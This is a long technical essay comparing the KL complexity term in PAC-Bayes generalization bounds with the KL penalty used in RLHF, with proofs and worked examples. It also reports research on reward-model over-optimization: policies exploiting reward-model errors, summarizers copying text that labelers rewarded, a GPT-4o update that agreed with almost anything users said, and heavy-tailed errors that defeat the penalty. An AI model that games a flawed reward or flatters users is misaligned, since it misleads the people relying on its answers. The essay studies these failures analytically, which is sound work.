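# The KL term in PAC-Bayes bounds and the KL penalty in RLHF: why they differ and what can be certified

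## Two uses of the KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), uses it to bound how much worse a learned rule can do on new data than on its training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers, uses it as a penalty. Training raises a score for good answers, while the penalty discourages the model from moving away from where it started. In both cases, the divergence runs from a distribution produced by learning to one fixed beforehand, and researchers describe both uses as protection against overfitting. These similarities do not by themselves give the RLHF penalty the kind of guarantee that PAC-Bayes bounds provide.

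### The definition

For two distributions A and B over the same outcomes,

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) · ln [A(x) / B(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words: draw an outcome from A, take the logarithm of the ratio between A's probability for it and B's, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a language model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. Call the trained distribution A and the original B. "Yes" has become 1.8 times as probable, and ln 1.8 is about 0.588. "No" has become one fifth as probable, and ln 0.2 is about −1.609. The KL divergence KL(A‖B) is the average of these logarithms under A, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats.

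The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and swapping A and B in the example gives 0.51 nats. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore treats the common phrase "KL distance" as a colloquialism. The order matters most when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. A model that never answered "no" would have a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, from the even-handed original, but the divergence in the other direction would be infinite. KL(A‖B) is large when A favors outcomes that are nearly impossible under B, but increases only mildly when A abandons outcomes that are likely under B.

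### Learning from a sample

A spam filter illustrates the learning-theory setting. A hypothesis is any rule the learner might end up with, here a particular filter. The sample is a set of, say, 1,000 messages that people have marked as spam or not. A filter's empirical loss is its error rate on those messages, which anyone can calculate. Its expected loss is its error rate over the whole stream of mail from which the sample came. The filter's users care about the expected loss, but nobody can calculate it directly.

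If someone picks a single filter before looking at the sample, the two rates will usually agree to within about three percentage points. A learner instead searches through many filters and keeps one with a low empirical loss, which favors filters that do well on the sampled messages by luck. Overfitting occurs when the search goes so far that the empirical loss keeps falling while the expected loss stalls or rises.

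In PAC-Bayes theory, we fix a prior distribution P over hypotheses before seeing the sample, and the learner ends with another distribution Q. With high probability, the expected loss under Q exceeds the empirical loss by at most an amount that grows with KL(Q‖P), the complexity KL, and shrinks as the sample grows. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) describes this KL, also called relative entropy, as the usual measure of how much the learned hypothesis depends on the data.

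### Learning from human feedback

In RLHF the language model is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, and is written π. For each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y. Two early OpenAI papers set the pattern for later work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts and used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

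Stiennon and colleagues began with a reference policy, π_ref, which they had fine-tuned on summaries written by people. They collected summaries from it and from several other sources, and asked paid labelers which summary in each pair was better. They then trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number r(x, y), to predict those choices. Only differences between its scores matter at this stage. If one summary scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer it is about 73%. With a 2-point difference, it is about 88%.

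The last step trains the policy by reinforcement learning, starting from π_ref. The reward for a response is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The penalty subtracts 2.3β from the score of a response that is ten times as probable under π as under the reference policy. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π is KL(π‖π_ref), so training maximizes the average score minus β times that divergence. The policy KL is this divergence averaged over prompts as well. The coefficient β sets how much the average score must rise to offset each additional nat of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they instead chose a target divergence, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerfulness, and used a feedback controller to adjust β to reach it.

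"Reward" can mean three things in this pipeline. The learned reward is r(x, y), the score that training maximizes. The rated reward is the average score that raters from a stated pool would give the response. The true reward is the quality that the developers want, which raters may misjudge.

The early papers already contain a gap of each kind. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the gap was between the reward model and the labelers. Labelers improved summaries by small edits, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which showed that the model favored length more than people did. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the reward model learned the labelers' preferences well, but those preferences were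 a poor guide to quality. Their summarizers copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, but the researchers did not believe that the copies were better than what people had written. They suspected that labelers were checking for copied text because it was quick to do.

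The second gap has since appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and rolled it back three days later because the updated model agreed with almost anything users told it. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users, and that users in the trial comparisons preferred the new version.

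### How the two terms come to look alike

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the KL term improves generalization by "preventing the policy from overfitting the reward signal". The sentence is background in a paper about which ways of coding the penalty produce the correct gradient. It cites Stiennon and colleagues (2020), where a figure caption says that optimizing against the reward model first improves summaries and "eventually overfits". Neither paper claims that a theorem about finite samples explains the effect, but the word "overfitting" could easily lead a reader who knows learning theory to assume that one does.

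A second route goes through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, remark that one can think of overfitting as a special case of the law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. A reader of leogao's *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the forum post that announced the paper, quoted the remark and asked whether it suggests that "regularization is also the general solution to Goodharting". The reader had in mind a simpler reward model, not a KL penalty on the policy. The remark does not support that conclusion, because a cure for one case of Goodhart's law need not work for the others. A respondent in the thread agreed that regularization probably helps a lot, but pointed out that it fails when the simplest pattern in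 the training data is a bad one, or when the data are faulty.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization more sharply. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different data. RLHF researchers use "over-optimization" for cases where the policy's reward model score improves on new prompts as well as old ones, but that score is the wrong objective. I think most people who use the word "overfitting" for RLHF would accept this distinction if pressed, but using the same word for both problems makes it easy to overlook.

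The closest formal similarity comes from work on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses among actions and sees a reward only for the action it took. Gouverneur and colleagues study the offline version, where the learner must use a log of past actions and rewards to choose one policy. The distributions in the PAC-Bayes bound are themselves policies. With high probability, the expected reward of a policy π is at least its estimated reward minus KL(π‖μ)/λ, minus terms that are the same for every policy. The prior policy μ and the positive number λ are both fixed before anyone sees the log. Maximizing the guaranteed reward therefore means maximizing the estimated reward minus KL(π‖μ)/λ. This is the RLHF objective with β = 1/λ, π_ref = μ, and the learned reward in place of the estimate.

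Gouverneur and colleagues add that such bounds motivated a family of methods that penalize relative entropy, including Relative Entropy Policy Search, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This claim concerns the methods' origin and shared form. Their theorems concern rewards received from the environment, from which they build an unbiased estimate of the reward the learner wants. A reward model's score is not guaranteed to provide such an estimate. The early RLHF papers also used PPO to train the policy, so PPO's built-in penalty can be confused with the RLHF penalty. As Gao and colleagues point out, PPO's penalty keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, whereas the RLHF penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

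Bayesian vocabulary also links the two. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) observes that the motivation for the RLHF penalty "is not widely understood" and argues that KL-penalized training amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. On that reading, the reference policy is a prior, which is also the PAC-Bayes name for P.

### The best reason for the analogy

The comparison rests on more than shared terms and notation. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". In the style tasks, where labelers judged only style, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues also cited variety and the reward model's limited range, explaining that the penalty keeps outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. *Deep Reinforcement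 Learning* (2026) still introduces the penalty by warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

This resembles the spam filter. A reward model is a hypothesis fitted to a finite sample, so its agreement with labelers on that sample is evidence mainly about similar responses. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses with high scores, and some responses score highly because the reward model overrates them. The search finds these responses for the same reason that a search for low empirical loss finds filters that did well on the sample by luck. In both cases, a term that keeps the search near its starting point limits the damage.

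Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model at a range of values of β and had labelers compare the results with the reference summaries. Labelers judged the summaries better after a little optimization. With more, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences were anti-correlated with its predictions. The researchers had expected the reward model to be imperfect because it had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Of these limitations, only the small number of comparisons is the kind of problem that a PAC-Bayes bound addresses.

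Ziegler and colleagues had some evidence that the narrow range matters by itself. They trained one set of summarizers on 60,000 labels for the original model's outputs, and another on the same number of labels collected throughout training for the policy's outputs as it changed. Labelers preferred the second set by roughly two to one. The result is suggestive at most, because training runs varied a good deal and the style tasks showed no such difference.

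Recent practice also suggests that the penalty mainly limits over-optimization of the reward, rather than sampling error. According to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026. It has been disappearing from the training of reasoning models and agents, where a program can often check the answer and no reward model is needed. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the systems trained without it, and notes that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization. The training prompts in those systems are still a finite sample, so a better reward would be a poor reason to drop the penalty if its main purpose were to control sampling error. Speed is also a factor, since the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to make training improve faster.

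Which conclusions about the complexity KL in a PAC-Bayes bound also hold for the policy KL in RLHF? And can anyone compute a certificate for an RLHF policy, meaning a lower bound on its true reward that is calculated from available data and holds with a stated probability?

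## What the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound measures

The exact form of a PAC-Bayes bound needs a little notation. Write R(h) for the expected loss of a hypothesis h, R̂(h) for its empirical loss on n independent examples, and E_Q for an average over hypotheses drawn from Q. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, that n is at least 8, and that someone fixed the prior P before the sample arrived. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

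E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ].

The square-root term, called the slack, is the most by which the expected loss can exceed the empirical loss. Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, the learner can choose Q after studying the sample and trying any number of candidates. The right side can be computed from P, Q and the sample, so the bound is a certificate.

In the spam example, suppose KL(Q‖P) is 10 nats and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 marked messages, ln(2√n/δ) is about 8.3, so the slack is √(18.3/20,000), or about 0.030. A filter with an empirical loss of 4% then has an expected loss of at most about 7%, with 95% confidence. With a million messages, the slack falls to about 0.003. With 10,000 messages, the slack would be 0.020 even if Q equaled P, because even a rule chosen in advance can, by chance, do better on the sample than on new messages. A KL of 1,000 nats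 raises the slack to 0.22. At about 20,000 nats the slack reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous, since no loss can exceed 1.

More data shrinks the slack only if the KL grows more slowly than n. The KL can grow because Q depends on the sample and may well move further from P as n increases. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, treats growth faster than ln n as the usual case in machine learning.

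### The change-of-measure inequality

The proof starts from an inequality that has nothing to do with samples. For any bounded function f of the hypothesis,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp f].

Kullback knew this for finite sets of hypotheses, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a short proof. Define a distribution that reweights P toward hypotheses where f is large:

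P_f(h) = P(h) · exp f(h) / E_P[exp f].

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting P_f into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[exp f].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero, and moving E_Q[f] to the other side gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when Q is P_f.

For example, let P spread its probability evenly over 1,000 filters, and let f be 5 for one of them and 0 for the rest. The last term, ln E_P[exp f], is 0.14, because P gives the filter with f = 5 so little probability. If the learner always picks that filter, the average of f under Q is 5, and the KL from P is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The inequality is then 5 ≤ 7.05. In general, Q can have a high average f only if P gives enough probability to filters with large f, or if Q is far from P.

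### From the inequality to the bound

To obtain a PAC-Bayes bound, let f measure how misleading the sample is about each hypothesis. A convenient choice is f(h) = 2n · (R(h) − R̂(h))². The change-of-measure inequality becomes

E_Q[2n(R − R̂)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(2n(R − R̂)²)].

The learner's choice of Q affects the right side only through the KL term. The last term depends on the sample and P, so it remains to show that it is small for most samples.

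For a hypothesis h fixed in advance, the empirical loss R̂(h) is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean R(h). Its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), so 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))² is at most 1/2 on average. The exponential gives extra weight to samples where R̂(h) is far from R(h), but these are rare enough that the average of exp(2n(R(h) − R̂(h))²) over samples is at most 2√n. Maurer proved this bound with a different exponent, n times the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R̂(h) and R(h). By Pinsker's inequality, that exponent is at least 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))², so the bound holds here too.

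Since the limit of 2√n applies to every fixed h, it also applies to the average over hypotheses drawn from P. P does not depend on the sample, so the order of the two averages makes no difference: E_P[exp f] also has an average of at most 2√n over samples. Markov's inequality now applies. A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 2√n exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

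E_Q[2n(R − R̂)²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) for every Q.

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so 2n(E_Q[R] − E_Q[R̂])² has the same upper bound. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root completes the proof.

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. Alquier reproduces a general version by McAllester that would give a slack of 0.047 instead of 0.030 in the example with 10 nats and 10,000 messages. The 0.030 bound is tighter because its logarithmic terms are smaller, and the KL enters both bounds in the same way. Maurer could not say whether the remaining ln(2√n) is necessary, but showed that removing it would take a different kind of proof.

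The gain is bigger when the empirical loss is close to zero. Keeping the coin divergence instead of applying Pinsker's inequality then gives a bound that shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n. With zero empirical loss, a KL term of 10 nats and 10,000 messages, the bound on the expected loss is 0.0018.

A version due to Olivier Catoni shows more directly how the weight on the KL depends on the sample size. Choose a positive number λ in advance and set f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)). Hoeffding's inequality limits the average of exp f over samples to exp(λ²/(8n)) for each fixed hypothesis, and the same argument gives

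E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The Q that minimizes this bound minimizes the empirical loss plus KL(Q‖P)/λ. It reweights P in proportion to exp(−λR̂(h)), so it is another case of P_f. An additional nat of KL lowers the bound only if it reduces the empirical loss by more than 1/λ. For a KL of 10 nats and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 1,020 with 10,000 examples and about 10,200 with a million. This threshold therefore falls from about 0.001 to 0.0001, because the empirical loss on a larger sample is a more reliable estimate of the true loss. Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), includes bounds for a single hypothesis drawn from Q as well as for the average over Q.

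### The step that makes the guarantee possible

The change-of-measure inequality holds for any two distributions and any bounded function. It gives a guarantee about learning only when something limits E_P[exp f]. In PAC-Bayes, that limit holds because, for each fixed hypothesis, the empirical loss is an unbiased average of n independent draws of the same loss that is being bounded. The proof needs no assumption about what the mail looks like, how hard spam is to detect or how the filters work.

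Suppose instead that the recorded loss is too low by 0.05 on average, for every hypothesis. As the sample grows, R(h) − R̂(h) approaches 0.05 instead of zero. At n = 10,000, f(h) is then around 50 and exp f(h) is around e⁵⁰, but the proof requires an average of at most 200. The bound needs an extra 0.05 of slack, which more data from the same source won't remove.

In the spam example, this could happen if the people marking messages regularly mistook one kind of scam for legitimate mail. The PAC-Bayes bound would still apply to how often the filter disagrees with their marks, but not to its error rate on actual spam. A filter that copied the mistake perfectly would get a low error bound while letting those scams through.

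The other conditions are easier to relax. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) replaces the fixed range with a limit on the average squared loss, for nonnegative losses. Independence can also be relaxed, as in some of the language-model bounds below, as long as each recorded loss is still correct on average given what came before it. A reward model's proxy error can also replace f in the change-of-measure inequality, but the inequality itself does not limit the exponential moment.

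### The prior

The proof swaps the order of two averages, one over samples and one over hypotheses drawn from P, and this step fails if P depends on the sample. For example, a filter could memorize the 10,000 sampled messages with their marks and let all other mail through. Its empirical loss would be zero, but if half of all mail is spam and new messages rarely repeat old ones, its expected loss would be about 0.5. Someone who chose P after seeing the sample could put all of P on this filter, report a KL of zero and claim an expected loss of at most 0.020.

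A prior fixed in advance rules this out. Even if it somehow listed the right messages and spread its probability evenly over the 2^10,000 ways of marking them, the KL term for choosing the one correct set of marks would be 10,000 · ln 2, or about 6,931 nats. The slack would then be 0.59, which is consistent with the filter's real loss of 0.5.

The same calculation applies whenever a learner picks one of M candidates under a uniform prior. Q puts probability 1 on the chosen candidate and P gives it 1/M, so the KL is ln M. Doubling the number of candidates adds 0.69 nats to the KL, however similar they are. In Alquier's example, a learner picks from 100 classifiers using 1,000 examples, and the best has an empirical loss of 0.26. A simpler bound for finite sets, without the ln(2√n) term, limits that classifier's expected loss to 0.322 with 95% confidence.

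In a second example from Alquier, this approach fails for a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. ln M is about 693,000 nats and the slack is about 5.9, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not follow from the formula but would also make the bound vacuous.) Even with a million images, the slack would be 0.59, which is above the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

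If the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, the KL is ln(1/P(h)). A prior that happens to favor good hypotheses can therefore give a much tighter bound than one that favors bad ones. If P(h) is zero, the KL is infinite. The bound is valid in every case because the proof requires only that P does not depend on the sample. P is called a prior, but it need not represent anyone's beliefs.

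The prior P can still depend on the data if the bound accounts for that dependence. The simplest method, which Alquier traces to Seeger, is to split the sample, build P from the first part and compute the bound on the second, which makes n smaller. Dziugaite and Roy showed that P may also depend on the whole sample if no single example can change it much, but the bound then has extra terms.

These methods made PAC-Bayes useful for neural networks. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy bounded the error rate of networks that read handwritten digits at 0.16 to 0.22, when the actual error rate was about 0.03. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used sample splitting to reach a bound of 0.0279 on the same task, with a test error of about 0.02.

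### Bounds computed for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) extended them to models that write fluent text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) certified prompts instead of models. Some of their results are below, with the score for random guessing. Losses in bits measure how poorly a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word).

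| What the bound covers | Data | Certified loss | Bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, trained in compressed form | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens, counted as documents | Bits per token on new documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, compressed after training | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | Bits per token after contexts in the data | 7.61 | 15.62 |
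| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | Bits per token after contexts in the data | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | Bits per token after contexts in the data | 6.39 | 14.97 |
| One prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 150–300 labeled comments | Error rate in detecting hate speech | 0.468 | 0.5 |

The bounds for language models measure complexity by file size. When Q puts all its probability on one model h, the KL term equals ln(1/P(h)). The prior P gives more probability to models that a short computer file can describe, so this term is about 0.69 nats per bit of the compressed model, plus a small correction. The loss, measured in bits per token, has no upper limit, so both papers mix each model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, which keeps any token's probability from falling to nearly zero.

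To get the first result, Lotfi and colleagues had to compress GPT-2 severely. They trained only a small set of numbers, from which they computed all the changes to the model's weights. The resulting model had a bound of 12.12 bits and a measured loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, and much of its output was ungrammatical. The same architecture trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its file was too large for the number of training documents. Its bound was therefore 70.76 bits, which is useless because guessing has a much lower loss.

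Counting tokens instead of documents makes n much larger. Tokens in a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the tokens before it. The differences average zero, and Azuma's inequality, which does not require independence, shows that their sum is unlikely to be large. The resulting bound covers only the expected loss if someone redrew each next token after the contexts already in the data, not the loss on new contexts.

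This narrower quantity still seems to track ordinary performance. An estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though across only four sizes of GPT-2. A bound of 7.6 bits also reflects more than word frequencies, since the best bound for simple models that predict each token from at most the previous few was 10.5 bits.

The LLaMA2 results show how a large sample can offset a large KL term. At 2 bits per weight, 7 billion weights amount to roughly 10 billion nats. Dividing this by twice the 1.2 trillion tokens and taking the square root gives a slack of about 6% of the loss's range. For 70 billion weights, the slack is about 20%. The larger model predicts text better, but its bound is worse because it has more weights.

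Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that all these bounds apply to compressed models, and that nothing limits how much a compressed model differs from the original. The objection is strongest for the first GPT-2 result, where the certified model was a poor substitute for the original. It matters less for the LLaMA2 models, whose compressed versions are public and can be used directly. Than and Phan's own bounds avoid both compression and PAC-Bayes by dividing the input space into regions. For one large image classifier with a validation error of 0.2, they obtained a bound of 0.3.

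A prior can also start from a pretrained model. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on two yes-or-no language tasks and coded only the change from its initial weights. The error bounds were 35% and 39% when they started from the pretrained weights, compared with 72% and 53%, both worse than guessing, when they started from random weights. The coded change had the same number of dimensions in each case, so the bounds presumably improved mostly because the pretrained model fit the data better for a similar number of nats.

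Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA, which Meta had fine-tuned for dialogue. These bounds were worse than those for the base models because the certified loss is next-token prediction on a general text corpus, and fine-tuning for dialogue made the models worse at that. The worse bounds do not mean that the chat models give worse answers.

In the work on prompts, the model's weights stay fixed and the hypothesis is the instruction that accompanies each comment. The prior is a language model's probability distribution over text, so the KL for a chosen prompt is the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability under that model. The idea comes from Akinwande and colleagues, who used it for image classification in 2023. Madras and colleagues report that those bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error but relied on much more data,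 with about 10,000 examples for one image set.

With a few hundred comments, the choice of prior determined whether Madras and colleagues obtained a useful bound. Their best bound, 0.468 at 90% confidence, was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?" under a prior that used a short description of the task to favor relevant prompts. The KL was 17.4 nats, and the prompt's test error was 0.112. A longer prompt, which they had optimized for accuracy alone, had a KL of 83.3 nats and a bound of 1.63, although its test error was only slightly higher at 0.141.

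They also tried one handwritten prompt under two priors. Adding a task description to the prior reduced the KL from 39.6 to 26.9 nats, and at a common sample size the bound fell from 0.818 to 0.644. The prompt's test error was 0.145 both times. Part of the fall in the bound came from a lower training error in the second run, but most came from the prior. They built a third prior from prompts found in an earlier run. Its bound of 0.695 is valid only if that run used different labeled comments from those used to compute the bound.

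Researchers have since applied the method to reinforcement learning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on checkable rewards, such as unit tests for a model's code. It certifies the expected reward over new prompts and the model's sampled responses. Each check samples the same reward that the bound concerns, so the data satisfy the proof's unbiasedness condition.

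## What the KL penalty in RLHF measures

For a single prompt x, RLHF training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the learned reward and E_π averages over responses y drawn from π. The change-of-measure inequality gives the best policy almost immediately. Let π take the place of Q and π_ref the place of P, set f = r/β, and multiply by β:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ β · ln E_ref[exp(r/β)],

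where E_ref averages over responses from π_ref. The right side does not depend on π, so no policy can exceed it. Exactly one policy reaches it, the reference policy reweighted by exp f:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) = E_ref[exp(r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any other policy π, the objective is β · KL(π‖π*) below its maximum, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*).

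The coefficient β sets how strongly π* favors high scores. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is exp(1/β) times larger under π* than under π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.03, which give factors of about 22,000 and about 3 × 10¹⁴. A response that π_ref never produces also has zero probability under π*, whatever its score.

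### A prior over responses

π* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, which is a prior multiplied by a likelihood and rescaled. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Training is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a given model can represent.

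Korbak and colleagues' main argument for the penalty is that it preserves the variety of the original model. Without it, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model r matched people's preferences perfectly. They concede that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best output. A developer who wants variety could also reward it directly.

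The Bayesian reading contains no sample size. In ordinary Bayesian inference, each observation adds a log-likelihood term to the exponent, so the data gain weight against the prior as they accumulate. The exponent r/β has no such sum. Training the reward model on ten times as many comparisons may make r more accurate, but its weight against π_ref remains 1/β. The prior π_ref is also a distribution over responses, whereas a PAC-Bayes prior is a distribution over the rules a learner might adopt.

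The "evidence" is the assumption that the policy is optimal for r. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, though they acknowledge that reward models are imperfect proxies that policies can exploit. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, π* raises that response's probability as much as it would if the response were actually one point better.

They also note that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the policy KL, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The change-of-measure inequality helps explain that relationship and also bounds how much harm the reward model's errors can do.

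### How far the average error can rise

The proxy error e(x, y) is the learned reward minus the true reward. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, because it leaves π* unchanged. What matters is how much the average error rises as the policy moves away from π_ref. For a positive number t, let f = t · (e − E_ref[e]). The inequality also holds for unbounded f if its last term is finite, so

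t · (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(t · (e − E_ref[e]))].

Now assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy, which means that the last term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. Dividing by t leaves KL/t + tσ²/2 on the right, which is smallest when t = √(2KL)/σ. The result is

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π_ref)).

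If the same σ works for every prompt, the bound also holds on average over prompts.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives this bound for the reward instead of the error. The bound limits how far the learned reward can rise at a given KL, whatever the training algorithm. The square root in the bound matches the pattern that Bai and colleagues observed.

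At 10 nats, the average error can rise by 4.5σ. That is a large KL for a policy. Mroueh also shows that drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score gives a policy KL of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that reaches 10 nats when n is about 60,000. If the errors are normally distributed, the policy that reweights π_ref by exp(te) reaches the full 4.5σ because it optimizes error alone. RLHF optimizes the learned reward, of which the error is only a part, so the rise will usually be smaller.

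The bound also implies that the true reward rises by at least the gain in learned reward minus σ√(2KL). Mroueh's bound limits the gain in learned reward to the learned reward's scale times √(2KL), so this guaranteed rise can be positive only if the errors have a smaller scale than the learned reward. Reducing the KL does not relax this requirement.

In the spam example, a larger sample shrank the PAC-Bayes slack at the same KL. The 4.5σ term does not depend on the sample size n, so more comparisons reduce it only if they produce a reward model with a smaller σ, and the inequality does not imply that they will.

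*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a model in which the amount of data limits reward separately from the KL. In this model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are candidates for any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy can raise the true reward by at most σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}). The logarithmic term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the others. Ten times as many comparisons raise this term by only about 2.3 nats.

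A law of this shape fit their experiments closely. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models. As in PAC-Bayes, more data justify moving further from the starting point, but here more data do not change the σ√(2KL) limit. In this model, the comparisons also always reflect the true reward apart from random noise, so no rater is consistently wrong.

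### An assumption in place of sampling

The PAC-Bayes proof uses independent sampling to bound the exponential moment. In the bound on the proxy error, the reward model is already fixed and the average is over responses from π_ref, so the limit t²σ²/2 is an assumption about how often, and by how much, the reward model's scores are wrong on the reference policy's responses.

The assumption is hard to check because it concerns very rare responses. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from π_ref can put all its probability on a set of responses that π_ref produces once in 22,000 attempts. With about the same divergence, it can instead put 1% of its probability on a single response whose probability under π_ref is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone measuring the errors on responses sampled from π_ref would need far more than 22,000 samples to learn much about the first set, and would never see the second response.

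Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding c falls more slowly than exp(−ac) for every a > 0. The average of exp(te) is then infinite for every t > 0, so the change-of-measure inequality no longer limits the error. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, Z(x) is also infinite, so π* does not exist.

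Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, another distribution can have an average as high as one likes while its KL from the first is as small as one likes. One can construct it by choosing a number c and a high threshold T, raising the total probability of rewards above T to c/T, and keeping the relative probabilities on each side of T unchanged. Rewards above T now contribute at least c to the average. If q was the original probability of exceeding T, the KL is at most about (c/T) · ln(1/q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than T, so the KL approaches zero as T rises, while rewards above T still contribute at least c.

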